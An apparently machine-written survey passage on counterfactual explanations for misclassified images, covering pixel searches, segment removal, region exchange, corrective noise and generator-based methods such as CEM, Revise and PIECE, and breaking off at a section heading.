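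They give no pixel counts for these five digits, but they do for a set of smaller digits, 8 by 8 pixels, which they treated as a table of 64 numbers. There the penalty used the correlation between pixels instead of their distance. Among corrections of middling L2 size, XA-L0 changed 2.7 pixels on average, against 29.8 for a plain L0 penalty. The search with the plain penalty only had to correct the label and keep the count low, so 29.8 suggests that it stopped far from the true minimum. Part of XA-L0's advantage may therefore be that it is easier to optimise.

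The photographs came from Flowers-102, which has 102 classes of flowers. Kuriabov and colleagues again show five corrections, but they measured 50. The edge-aware version changed considerably fewer pixels than CEM at a similar L2 size. It also changed fewer pixels than SEDC, and the total change was smaller. SEDC replaces whole patches of the image, so it scores poorly on any measure that counts changed pixels.

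The changed pixels were also closer to detected edges than those of either comparison method. This is weak evidence, because the method favors pixels near edges and the test measures the same closeness. Kuriabov and colleagues did not test the corrections with users, so it is unclear whether people understand them better. Kuriabov and colleagues also reuse the distance-based penalty in a measure of robustness, the tolerance-region confusion matrix.

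### Removing segments

Instead of steering thousands of separate pixels towards one another, a search can change them in groups from the start. SEDC, short for "search for evidence counterfactual", does this. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, first divide the image into segments, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They then look for a small set of segments whose removal changes the label, where removing a segment means painting it over or blurring it. A targeted version, SEDC-T, continues until the classifier gives a chosen label, which for a correction is the true one:

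1. Remove each segment on its own and classify each result.
2. If none has the target label, pick the result in which the target's score compares best with the score of the originally predicted label.
3. Remove each remaining segment in addition, one at a time, and classify again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a result has the target label. Step 2 may go back to a smaller set that an earlier round passed over.

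The search needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. A photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments, so finding a set of two took at least 37 + 36 = 73 classifications. The search is greedy and may miss the smallest set. Vermeire and Martens checked 100 photographs of cats to see whether part of the set found by the untargeted version would have been enough. They found a sufficient part in two photographs and none in 96. The other two had too many subsets to check within 15 seconds, over eight million for a set of 23 segments. The check covered only parts of the set already found, so a smaller set could still exist elsewhere in the image.

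SEDC-T, which removes segments of an image, reached the correct label for 1,831 of 2,121 misclassified ImageNet photographs (86%) within 15 seconds per image. The photographs covered the network's five most frequent mistakes for each of 20 classes. In a separate set of 30 tigers misclassified as tiger cats, SEDC-T corrected 29 by removing parts of the tiger, not the background. Removing the cylinder corrected a revolver misclassified as a pencil sharpener, and removing a patch of cloud that looked like an exhaust plume corrected a beacon misclassified as a missile.

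Many of the failures involve predictions that were arguably not wrong. SEDC-T failed for 36 of the 57 images that the network classified as "desk" but whose official label was "mouse" (the computer kind), and these pictures showed both objects. In one picture classified as "desktop computer", removing everything except the mouse changed the network's prediction to "fly".

### What to paint over the segment

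That answer shows that the classifier responds to the colour, shape and edges of a flat grey patch as well as to the loss of what the patch covers. In another example, Vermeire and Martens blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck in a photograph classified as "military uniform", and the label became "mask". It is hard to see how removing ribbons would reveal a mask, so the blurred patches probably contributed.

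The four-pixel example shows how much can depend on the replacement. The pixels are in a row with values (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and each is its own segment. The true label trails the predicted one by 0.5. The middle column gives the effect of replacing each pixel in turn.

| Replacement | Effect on the score gap, pixels 1 to 4 | Removed set |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.4, +0.8, −0.25, −0.1 | pixel 2 |
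| Mean of the image (0.4) | +0.4, +0.4, −0.05, +0.3 | pixels 1 and 2 |
| Blur (average with direct neighbours) | +0.6, +0.3, −0.02, +0.2 | pixel 1 |

If we replace pixels with black, the second pixel explains the error and the first seems to count in favour of the true label. The first pixel alone explains the error if we use blur instead, even though the classifier and image are the same.

Vermeire and Martens recognise that black has little effect on areas that are already dark, and they expect blurring to work when details matter and averaging when shapes and edges do. Answers for real images can be more stable than the ones in the table. For the chihuahua, which the classifier labelled a French bulldog after the removal, the mean colour, random pixels and blurring all identified the nose. But that is only one image, so it is still worth trying more than one replacement when using the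 method on an error.

### Copying regions from another image

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) copies regions from a reference image that the classifier already gives the target label. This can add something the picture lacks, which removal cannot do. The copying takes place inside the network, not in the picture. The network's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn a photograph into a coarse grid of cells, and the later layers choose the label from that grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describe one part of the image. For the paper's bird photographs, the grid was 7 by 7 with 512 numbers per cell.

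The search tries replacing each cell of the original with each cell of the reference, for a total of 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps. It runs the rest of the network on each, keeps the swap that raises the target label's probability most, and repeats until the label changes. Testing all combinations of two swaps would take about 2.8 million runs, so this search too is greedy. On average it needed 2.67 swaps for MNIST digits, 7.4 for birds when the target was a random species, and 5.3 for birds when the target was a similar species.

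Two of their examples are misclassifications. In one, the network classified a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird in a photograph where the red spot on the wing was hardly visible. With another red-winged blackbird as the reference, the best swap copied the red spot. This suggests that the network went wrong because the spot was missing, which painting over parts of the photograph could not have shown.

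Goyal and colleagues made their composite pictures only as illustrations, by pasting the matching parts of the photographs together. The label changes when the network classifies the edited grid. Neighbouring cells in the grid describe overlapping parts of the picture, so there may be no picture that would produce exactly that grid. Strictly, the method gives no corrected image and no perturbation to measure.

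The result also depends on the reference image. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which presents a rival method, criticises region exchange for relying heavily on the quality of a randomly chosen image. Goyal and colleagues had earlier found that, with different references of the same class, the best cell to replace in the original was the same 78% of the time, though the content copied into it could still differ.

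A more awkward problem is that the two swapped cells may show different things. In one case the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs, and overall the cells showed the same body part only 20% of the time. The method in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) therefore draws on several reference images and favours cells with similar content. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) also restricts swaps to the object itself, which a separate program outlines. In that paper's comparison on birds, the two cells showed the same part in 6.8% of cases with the 2019 method, 30.2% with the 2022 method and 29.1% with the 2025 method. The average number of swaps was 3.5, 3.2 and 3.0 respectively.

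### Exchange designed for errors

In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025), the same three researchers built a version specifically for misclassified images. The search first estimates how much each cell contributes to the prediction, a step they call saliency partition, then replaces the cell that contributes most instead of trying every cell.

Zhang and colleagues base the estimate on the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages how much a cell adds to the prediction over every combination of the other cells. With 49 cells, that would require 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion, for each cell. They instead use a single combination, with all the other cells present. They fade out the cell, run the rest of the network, and record how far the prediction falls. The fading weakens with distance from the cell, so the four adjacent cells are partly faded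 too, to about 54% of their strength.

This is a rough approximation. If two distant parts of a bird show the same marking and either is enough for the network to predict the label, fading only one changes little. Both parts therefore receive low values, even though together they decide the label. A true Shapley value would divide the credit between them.

The replacement cell comes from one of 20 correctly classified images and must have contributed strongly to that image's prediction. The program picks the cell that best combines similarity to the one it replaces with a high probability for the correct label. It repeats this until the label is correct or it reaches 100 rounds. Comparing the grid before and after gives two maps, one of regions that supported the wrong label and one of regions that support the right one. For a cactus wren misclassified as a roadrunner, the first map highlighted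 the head and the second the feet.

Zhang and colleagues scored these maps on photographs of birds and dogs. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred photograph and restored pixels in the order of importance given by the map. A good map raises the class score early. On birds, with the ResNet-50 network, their map scored 43.02 and the best competing method scored 41.31. With VGG-16, the same competing method scored higher, 39.26 to 34.25.

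The deletion test blurs the most important pixels first, and a lower score is better. The paper reports two scores for the same setting, 10.27 in the main comparison and 9.27 where it evaluates the partition step. The score without that step was 10.14, so the partition helped on this measure only if 9.27 is correct. Both tests score the maps, not how often the swaps corrected the label.

### What each kind of change can express

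| Unit of change | Can express | Cannot express | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | any change of shape, colour or texture | a ban on meaningless changes, unless a penalty adds one | the norm or penalty |
| Segments | that something in the picture misled the classifier | that something was missing | the segmentation and the replacement |
| Exchanged regions | that a feature of the true class was missing or unclear | a feature that no reference shows, or a detail finer than a grid cell | the reference images |

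For the 5 misread as a 3, SEDC could remove a stray stroke but not draw a missing one, because replacing a segment with black erases ink on MNIST's black background. Region exchange could copy the missing stroke from another 5, but each copied cell would cover a large part of the digit because the MNIST grid was only 4 by 4. A pixel search could draw or erase a stroke of any shape, but it could also leave scattered specks that correct the label just as well.

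The freedom to add new details to an image is sometimes useful. When Boreiko and colleagues altered photographs to push a classifier towards "Granny Smith", a type of apple, marks resembling text kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training images for that class, 53 of them from one picture agency. Adding that agency's watermark to the test images cut the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that were right from 61.1% to 43.8%, and from 90.3% to 53.2% in an ordinary network. Removing segments from a picture without a watermark could not have revealed the watermark problem.

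Restricting changes to the object gives results that people find sensible, but it hides any error that comes from the background. SEDC-T could trace the error to the cloud behind the beacon only because it could also change regions outside the beacon.

One way to avoid building in such a preference is to choose the region beforehand and test it as a hypothesis. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) describes a method in which the user marks the part of the image that may change and a generative model fills it in. With the beacon, one could allow changes only in the sky, then only in the tower, and see which change corrects the label. If both do, the error has no single location, and a method that returns one small region would not show this.

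## If faint noise can correct almost any error, what does a correction explain?

Researchers restrict corrections to a few pixels or one region because an unrestricted search succeeds too easily. In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) used the true label of each test image to search for faint noise that would correct the prediction. With this noise added, all three networks they tested classified every image correctly. If faint noise can correct every error, a successful correction may reveal nothing about why a particular error occurred.

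### Correcting every error

Kim and colleagues ran the signed-gradient search described earlier for 100 steps towards the true label. The search keeps raising the network's confidence in that label even after the prediction is right, so it doesn't return the smallest correction. They applied it to all the test images in two collections, including images the network already classified correctly. One of the collections, CIFAR-100, consists of small photographs in 100 classes. They tested a tight limit on how far each pixel could move, called "weak aid", and a loose limit, called "strong aid", which destroys the picture's visible content.

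| Images and network | Accuracy, unchanged | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.30% | 100% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 78.79% | 100% | 97.45% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.89% | 100% | 99.48% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.59% | 100% | 77.59% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.15% | 100% | 87.62% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100% | 91.53% |

VGG16 misclassified 28.41% of the ImageNet photographs, and weak aid corrected every error. One misclassified photograph showed an otterhound, which the network had labelled a Dandie Dinmont, a breed of terrier. After the change, the network labelled it an otterhound with maximum confidence.

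The paper limits the change to each pixel to 0.05 for weak aid and 10 for strong aid. Its formula keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Kuriabov and colleagues say people typically notice nothing below 10 levels, so the weak limit is slightly above that threshold. The strong limit is ten times the whole range, so it doesn't restrict the change at all. Each search step is a hundredth of the limit, which means weak aid moves a pixel by about an eighth of a brightness level at a time and strong aid by about 25 levels. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower success of strong aid to these large steps.

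The strong-aid figures are not correction rates, since the search may also have turned some right predictions wrong. It is also unclear what "correct" means in these figures. Freiesleben points out that an unrealistic input may have no true label, and a pattern in which nobody can see a dog is probably such an input.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the three network designs date from 2014 to 2018. They don't show how easily the same search would correct a classifier built in 2025 or 2026.

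Tao, Feng and colleagues had already made such corrections in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020). They called them hypocritical examples and worried that someone could secretly alter test images to make a poor classifier pass its evaluation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changes of at most 8 brightness levels raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 94.4% to 100%.

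They then tried networks that had learned nothing useful. A ResNet-18 trained on random labels classified 9.8% of the unchanged images correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and 100% of the altered ones. A simple untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%. Other untrained networks were harder to correct. VGG-16 reached only 57.25% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 reached 4.50% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

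The search can also correct an untrained network that mislabels a dog, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. So a successful correction is no evidence that the classifier nearly recognised the object.

### Why the noise works

Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like static. Researchers call this part the image manifold and picture it as a thin surface in a much larger space. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attack pushes an image off this surface and across a decision boundary, and that their corrections also move it off the surface but into the region of the true label. To test this, they approximated the surface from neighbouring images and measured how far the corrected images lay from it. The distance grew with the size of the perturbation, which fits their account. But almost any noise would move images further from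 the surface as it increased, so the measurement doesn't show that corrections work because they leave the surface.

Freiesleben gives a reason to expect this. A network is trained on only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays but has to assign every array one of a few labels. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, which makes its label unreliable. He was explaining why such searches on images usually end in a wrong label. If the same reasoning holds for corrections, the new label is right mainly because someone chose the correct label as the search's target.

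He also reports a rival explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argue that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so tiny changes to very many pixels add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each had a weight of 0.001 in a linear score, moving all of them by 0.05 in the right direction would shift the score by about 7.5. On this account, the search can succeed because the image has so many pixels, without having to find a strange region of the space.

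Kim and colleagues also looked for universal aid, a single perturbation that improves the predictions for many images at once. This is harder than finding a universal attack, which only has to push each image out of its correct region and into any other. Universal aid has to move each image into the region of its own true label, even though it shifts every image by the same amount in the same direction.

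Kim and colleagues made this easier by retraining the networks on altered images. The procedure keeps the main directions in which the training images vary, adds noise in ten further directions and discards the rest. This is meant to make the decision boundaries more perpendicular to the manifold, so that an image can move further from the manifold without changing its label. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, universal perturbations then gave higher accuracy than with the original network, especially when the perturbations were large. They found and scored each perturbation on the same one or two thousand images, so its effect on new images is unknown.

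To the extent that one noise pattern corrects errors on images from many classes, it can hardly consist of the features each image was missing, because an image of an otter and an image of a bicycle would be missing different features.

### How cheap are the wrong labels?

Correcting a misclassified image with a small change would be informative if the true label were the only other label that small changes could produce. Kuriabov and colleagues used what they call a tolerance-region confusion matrix to measure how many labels such changes can produce. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives images of class i the label j, while theirs counts how often some permitted change to an image of class i would produce the label j.

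They permit any change whose XA-L0 penalty (the penalty on scattered pixels described earlier) plus squared L2 size stays within a budget. They took 100 MNIST test images, ten of each digit, and searched from each image towards each label. They ran the search with several weights on the penalty and counted a label as reachable if any run produced it within the budget.

The vulnerability score is the number of pairs of an image and a wrong label that were reached, divided by 1,000. With 100 images and nine wrong labels for each, there are only 900 pairs to test, but the formula counts ten labels per image, so the highest possible score is 0.9.

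| Classifier | Budget 120 | Budget 350 | Budget 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |

(The paper gives the lowest budget as 120 in one place and 110 in another.) At the largest budget, the search could make the convolutional network classify each of the 100 digit images as any of the nine other digits. For the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the search succeeded for only 27 of the 900 pairs of image and target digit. The convolutional network was also the most accurate of the four classifiers on unchanged images.

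The comparison may make the forest's errors look harder to correct than they are. Kuriabov and colleagues searched for corrections using a surrogate network (the workaround for missing gradients described earlier), then tested each result on the forest itself. Every success is therefore real, but a failure may only mean that the surrogate misdirected the search. This makes the forest's score a lower bound, as are the scores for the decision tree and logistic regression, for which they used the same method. They searched the convolutional network directly.

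The larger budgets also allow more than faint noise. If each pair of pixels counts once, a solid white stroke three pixels wide and nine long uses about 250 of the budget. Some of the 900 changes might therefore be visible redrawings that a person would accept. But if most of them were, similar redrawings should also correct the forest's predictions, unless the search run on the forest missed them.

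### Does it follow that a correction explains nothing?

The results suggest an argument against reading much into a correction:

1. A faint perturbation can give almost any misclassified image its true label.
2. Perturbations of about the same size can give the same image most of the wrong labels.
3. If the true label costs about as much to reach as most wrong ones, reaching it says little about this particular error.

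There is strong evidence that almost any error can be corrected in ordinary networks of the kinds tested, when pixel changes are limited to 8 to 13 brightness levels and the true label is known.

The claim that all labels require equally large changes is less secure. Kuriabov and colleagues used 100 ordinary MNIST test images, not ones selected for being misclassified, so for most of them the true label needed no change. The matrix shows that small changes can produce wrong labels, but it doesn't compare these changes with the one needed to restore the true label of a misclassified image. A direct test would take misclassified digits, measure the change needed to reach each of the nine other labels, and record where the true one ranks. If the true label needed the smallest change for only about one image in nine, the size of the change would not help identify the true label.

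The true label is probably easier to reach than most other labels. Labels that a network ranks highly tend to require smaller changes, as in Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and an accurate network probably ranks the true label highly even when it misclassifies the image. Tao and colleagues also found that, for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the search succeeded much more often at correcting an error than at producing a chosen wrong label. For such networks, the assumption that all labels are equally hard to reach seems to be false.

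If the changes needed to reach different labels are about the same size, the existence and size of a correction don't distinguish the correct label from the others. For example, suppose the misread 5 needs a change of length 1.4 to be classified as a 5, 1.3 as an 8 and 1.5 as a 9. If it instead needed only 0.3 to be classified as a 5 and more than 1.3 for every other label, the size would be informative, because it would show that the network had nearly classified the image as a 5.

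But the argument doesn't cover the content of the perturbation. Even if equally small perturbations can reach nine labels, those perturbations differ, and the one that leads to 5 may contain a feature that the network associates with fives. How much a correction explains then depends on whether that feature is a real property of fives or a peculiarity of one network.

### Patterns that people cannot see

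Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the noise often contains real information about the class. They attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people cannot understand and small changes can destroy.

Their definition treats a feature as a function that gives each class a number for a given image. The feature is useful if the number for the true class is high on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays high even under the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A faint texture might average 0.6 for the true class on unchanged photographs and −0.4 after such perturbations. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use this texture, even though the texture is not robustly useful.

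They supported this with an experiment in which the labels look wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe and repeat it:

1. Take each training image, choose another label at random and add a faint perturbation that makes a trained network predict it.
2. Relabel the image with the chosen label, so that what looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
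3. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
4. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their true labels.

The visible content of the training images is unrelated to their new labels, so a network that learned from it alone should do no better than chance. The new network did better in both studies. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images of cats and help to identify them.

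A stricter version replaces the random choice with a fixed rule that moves every label up by one. With digits, every 5 would be perturbed towards 6 and labelled 6. A network that learned the visible shapes would classify an ordinary 5 as a 6 and get nearly every digit wrong. Networks trained on photographs perturbed and relabelled this way still did better than chance on the original task.

If a corrective perturbation works in the same way, the faint speckle that makes the classifier read the 5 correctly may add a pattern that real fives have and that is missing or too weak in this image. The correction would then be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier uses, but it would not show a person what was wrong with the handwriting. A person might also learn more from it about fives in general than about this one, because adding the pattern would push many other images towards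 5.

Some of the noise lacks this predictive content. Crawford and colleagues separate perturbations that use features of the data from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots of a single trained network. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and average their outputs. If the perturbation uses features of the data, the copies should respond to it too, since they learned from the same images.

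They measure how much the perturbation changes the copies' average output, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They then divide the result by the average distance between real images with the two labels in question. If the perturbation changes the copies' output by 0.08 and real images of the two classes differ by 0.8, the value is 0.1. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, while a value near 0 means the perturbation affects almost nothing except the network it was made for.

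On two sets of small photographs, a sizeable share of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while most perturbations above a certain size used features of the data. Looking for the smallest correction therefore seems to increase the chance of finding one that exploits a quirk of one network. Corrections that go well past the boundary, like those of Kim and colleagues, may contain more predictive features, but they can't be called minimal.

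Crawford and colleagues found that bugs are also fragile. When they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, images from an ordinary attack kept their new label 95.1% of the time. Images designed not to affect the other copies kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their original label.

Both checks are easy to apply to a correction, but they come from work on attacks, so they need some care with errors. A retrained copy may already classify the badly written 5 correctly. The corrective perturbation would then barely change its output, and the measure would be near 0 even if the perturbation contained real features of fives. In that case the more useful finding is that the error is specific to one network and goes away with retraining. Similarly, a small rotation might correct the original image without any perturbation, so one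 has to test the original alongside the corrected version.

### Is a noisy correction a counterfactual or an adversarial example?

A correction made of noise looks like an adversarial example but leads the classifier to the right label, so it is a difficult case for each position on how adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations.

Where the score is close to linear, the explanation method of Wachter and colleagues can take almost the same step as *DeepFool*. Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that an explanation method and an attack solve the same problem if both search through the same generative model, a network that produces realistic data. On tables of income and court records, explanation methods and attacks ranked the changes to the features very similarly (correlations of 0.90 to 1.00) when both followed gradients or both used a generative model.

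For a given image and target label, these calculations produce the same perturbation whether the target is the true label or an attacker's choice, so nobody can tell from the perturbation alone that it is a correction. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could distinguish an attack from an explanation. For a misclassified image, making that distinction requires someone who already knows what the image shows.

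*Semantics and explanation*, by Browne and Swift, accepts that explanations and attacks are produced by the same procedure and traces the difference between them to what the inputs mean. "If your income had been £45,000" explains a refused loan because people know what income is, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. Browne and Swift also reject two differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Attacks that alter a single pixel can change the label without explaining anything, so changing few features is not enough to make an explanation. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed.

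On this view, producing the right label does not make a noisy correction an explanation. Somebody would also have to be able to say what the changed pixels represent, such as a missing pen stroke. Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network instead, for example in a unit that responds to hubcaps, so that an explanation could refer to hubcaps rather than pixels. They acknowledge that many units have no clear meaning, and mention one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Freiesleben objects that meaningful inputs cannot be the whole difference between explanations and attacks, since researchers also design attacks for tables of meaningful features and develop separate methods for doing so.

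Freiesleben requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, so a noisy correction isn't one, however meaningless the noise. It isn't automatically a counterfactual either, because he reserves that term for the closest image with the wanted label. The otterhound corrected by weak aid isn't the closest such image, since the search continued long after the label had changed. By his definitions it is only an "alternative", a nearby image with a different label. It shows that a certain change was enough to get the right prediction, but not how much of that change was necessary.

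A search for the smallest correction would come closer to his definition of a counterfactual, but it could still find noise. He adds that people must be able to understand a counterfactual explanation, which would exclude most noise for the same reason Browne and Swift give.

Freiesleben also suggests that adversarial examples could be defined without the true label, as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. By this definition, a correction of the misread 5 that relies on a scatter of faint specks has the same defect as an attack, even though it produces the right label, because the specks are irrelevant to which digit the writer meant. Restoring a missing stroke would avoid this defect. A correction that uses the invisible patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe would probably still have it, because a pattern can reliably accompany fives without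 being part of what makes a digit a 5. Freiesleben admits that applying the definition requires knowing the causal structure, and that individual pixels may be the wrong level at which to describe it.

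## How are corrections made that look like real images?

Most of the searches described so far measure only the size of a change, and sometimes its position, so they can return faint speckle as easily as a missing pen stroke. To rule out speckle, *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) also requires the changed image to be reasonably probable among real images of the target class. For the 5 misread as a 3, the result must be an image that could appear in a collection of real handwritten 5s.

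Adding a condition on the correction usually makes the smallest possible change larger, and never makes it smaller. In the four-pixel example, the smallest correction had an L2 length of 0.20. If the third and fourth pixels form a single stroke in real images of the true class, the only plausible correction brightens both equally. Each must then rise by 0.333, which gives an L2 length of 0.47.

Nobody can compute how probable a given picture is among all real pictures, so the methods below use a stand-in, usually a second network trained on real images.

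### Penalties for unrealistic pixels

CEM, the contrastive explanation method that Dhurandhar and colleagues published in 2018, still searches over pixels but adds a penalty for looking unreal. It minimises

c · h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The term h penalises the wrong label, as in Carlini and Wagner's method. The next two terms form an elastic net, a mixture of L1 and squared L2 that leaves many pixels unchanged without putting the whole change on one. If we require an exact tie in the four-pixel example and set β to 0.2, the answer is (0.2, −0.05, 0, 0.05). The third pixel, which L2 would change, stays the same. The second and fourth pixels still change slightly, whereas L1 would change only the first.

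In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and speckle badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt version suggests that the image is unlike a real digit. But the term doesn't depend on which digit the image resembles. A 3 with a few changed pixels can still look like a real 3, in which case the term stays small even if the classifier now labels it a 5.

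Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) added a penalty that moves the changed image towards the right class. They average the codes of training images from that class to get a prototype, and penalise the squared distance between the changed image's code and the prototype. For the misread 5, this favours changes that make the image's code more like that of a typical 5. If the penalty is too strong, every correction will probably move towards the same average 5 and lose the writer's style.

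Neither penalty guarantees a counterfactual. Kenny and Keane (2020) ran both methods on 163 MNIST digits in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*. CEM found no counterfactual for 25 of the digits, and prototype guidance found none for 20.

### Searching a generator's codes

Another way to avoid speckle is to search over codes instead of pixels. The rebuilding half of an autoencoder can serve as a generator because it produces an image from any code. A variational autoencoder is trained so that codes between those of real images also tend to produce sensible images. Searching over its codes (its latent space) can only yield images the generator can produce.

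Revise, a method by Joshi and colleagues (2019), works this way. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, give its objective as

L(C(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

where z is the code, G the generator, C the classifier, L the classification loss for the target label y′, and d the distance from the original image x. This is the penalised search from earlier sections, except that the gradient passes back through the generator and changes z.

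When Theobald and colleagues tried Revise on MNIST, the results were generally better and less noisy than those of a pixel search, but some still didn't look real. One attempt to turn a 5 into a 1 produced a symbol that resembled no digit, although the classifier's probability for 1 had reached 0.99. They blame the gaps between classes in pixel space. Real 5s and real 1s occupy separate regions, and a classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary anywhere in between. The autoencoder reduces these gaps to thin layers in its latent space but doesn't remove them. When a search enters such a layer, the target probability can jump almost to 1, which stops the search before it reaches a real-looking digit. Averaging the loss over 50 classifiers hardly helped.

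To remedy this, Theobald and colleagues trained a new group of classifiers directly on the codes, which gave much more convincing pictures. As a result, the method explains only those classifiers. They say it can't be used to debug an existing one, so it can't show why a particular network misread a 5.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, drop the distance term. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, has three steps:

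1. Find the code z from which the generator best reproduces the original image.
2. Move z a short way in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target label on the generated image.
3. Repeat step 2 until the score reaches a chosen value, then return the generated image.

This method has no weight λ to tune. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops early. Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on the errors of a small MNIST network. They trained the network for only one pass through the data, to 97% accuracy, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. In one case, the network had classified a 6 as a 0. Each step of the search lengthened the stroke at the top left and raised the probability of a 6. They show more such cases but did not compare the method widely with others, because they aimed for ease of use rather than the best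 pictures.

A search over codes has a weakness that matters particularly for errors. The generator reproduces the original only approximately, and it is likely to make a badly written 5 neater. If the classifier already classifies the neater copy as a 5, the copying made the correction, not the search. One should therefore classify the reproduced image before changing its code.

### PIECE: resetting what is improbable

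Kenny and Keane's method, PIECE, is based on psychologists' observation that people tend to undo exceptional events when they imagine how things could have gone differently. For example, when people are told that a man died in a crash on an unusual route home, they tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route. PIECE similarly replaces exceptional feature values with normal ones in a network's last layer before the output, where each feature is either zero (inactive) or a positive number.

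Their worked case is an 8 that the network classified as a 3. The target is the true label, 8, and the method asks which of the image's feature values would be improbable in an 8:

1. Collect the training images that the network labels 8. For each feature, record how often it is active and fit a probability distribution to its values when it is.
2. Mark a feature of the misread image as exceptional if a value like it has a probability below 5% among those images. It may be inactive when it is nearly always active, or the reverse, or it may be active but unusually weak or strong.
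3. If the exceptional value counts against the label 8, replace it with the feature's expected value for 8s. Leave the other features alone.
4. Search the codes of a generator for an image whose features come as close as possible to the revised list.

Suppose a feature is active in 98% of the images labelled 8, with an average value of 1.6, but is zero in the misread image. A zero has a probability of only 2%, so the feature is exceptional. If its weight for the label 8 is positive, PIECE raises it to 1.6. If the weight is negative, PIECE leaves the feature at zero, because raising it would lower the score for 8.

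In the resulting picture, a cursive stroke completes the 8. Kenny and Keane compared it with the result of Min-Edit, which also used the generator's codes but searched directly for the target label. Min-Edit corrected the label too, but its changes were invisible. So a generator doesn't guarantee a visible correction if the search stops as soon as the label changes.

The 163 test digits included all 41 that the network had misclassified. Kenny and Keane report only averages over the whole set, so readers can't tell how well PIECE did on the errors alone.

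| Method | Digits without a result | Resemblance ratio (lower is better) | Usefulness as training data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 25 | 1.13 | 43.9% |
| Prototype guidance | 20 | 1.28 | 34.8% |
| Min-Edit, through the generator | 0 | 0.91 | 42.9% |
| PIECE | 0 | 0.72 | 69.3% |

The resemblance ratio uses two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the class the network had predicted. It divides the first autoencoder's error in reconstructing the image by the second's, so a value above 1 means the image still looks more like the old class. Van Looveren and Klaise devised this measure, and their method scored worst on it here. For the last column, Kenny and Keane trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the changed images alone and tested it on ordinary digits. With PIECE's images, it reached 69.3% of the accuracy it gets from the full training set.

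PIECE also did better on two other measures, but these are weaker evidence. The average probability of the target label was 0.99 for PIECE and 0.52 for Min-Edit, but Min-Edit stops at the decision boundary, where a value near 0.5 is expected. PIECE's images were also closer to training images in the network's last layer, but that is the layer where PIECE resets values to typical ones. None of the measures compares the changed digit with the original. A separate test on 60 correctly classified digits gives a rough idea of how much PIECE changes the pixels. When stopped just before the label changed, PIECE had altered the images significantly more than Min-Edit had, as measured by L1 distance.

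On CIFAR-10 photographs, half of which were misclassified, PIECE again did best on most measures, but its resemblance ratio was only slightly better than Min-Edit's (1.15 against 1.17). Delaney and colleagues later compared CEM, Revise and prototype guidance with people's own edits of misclassified digits.

### Why robust classifiers give visible changes

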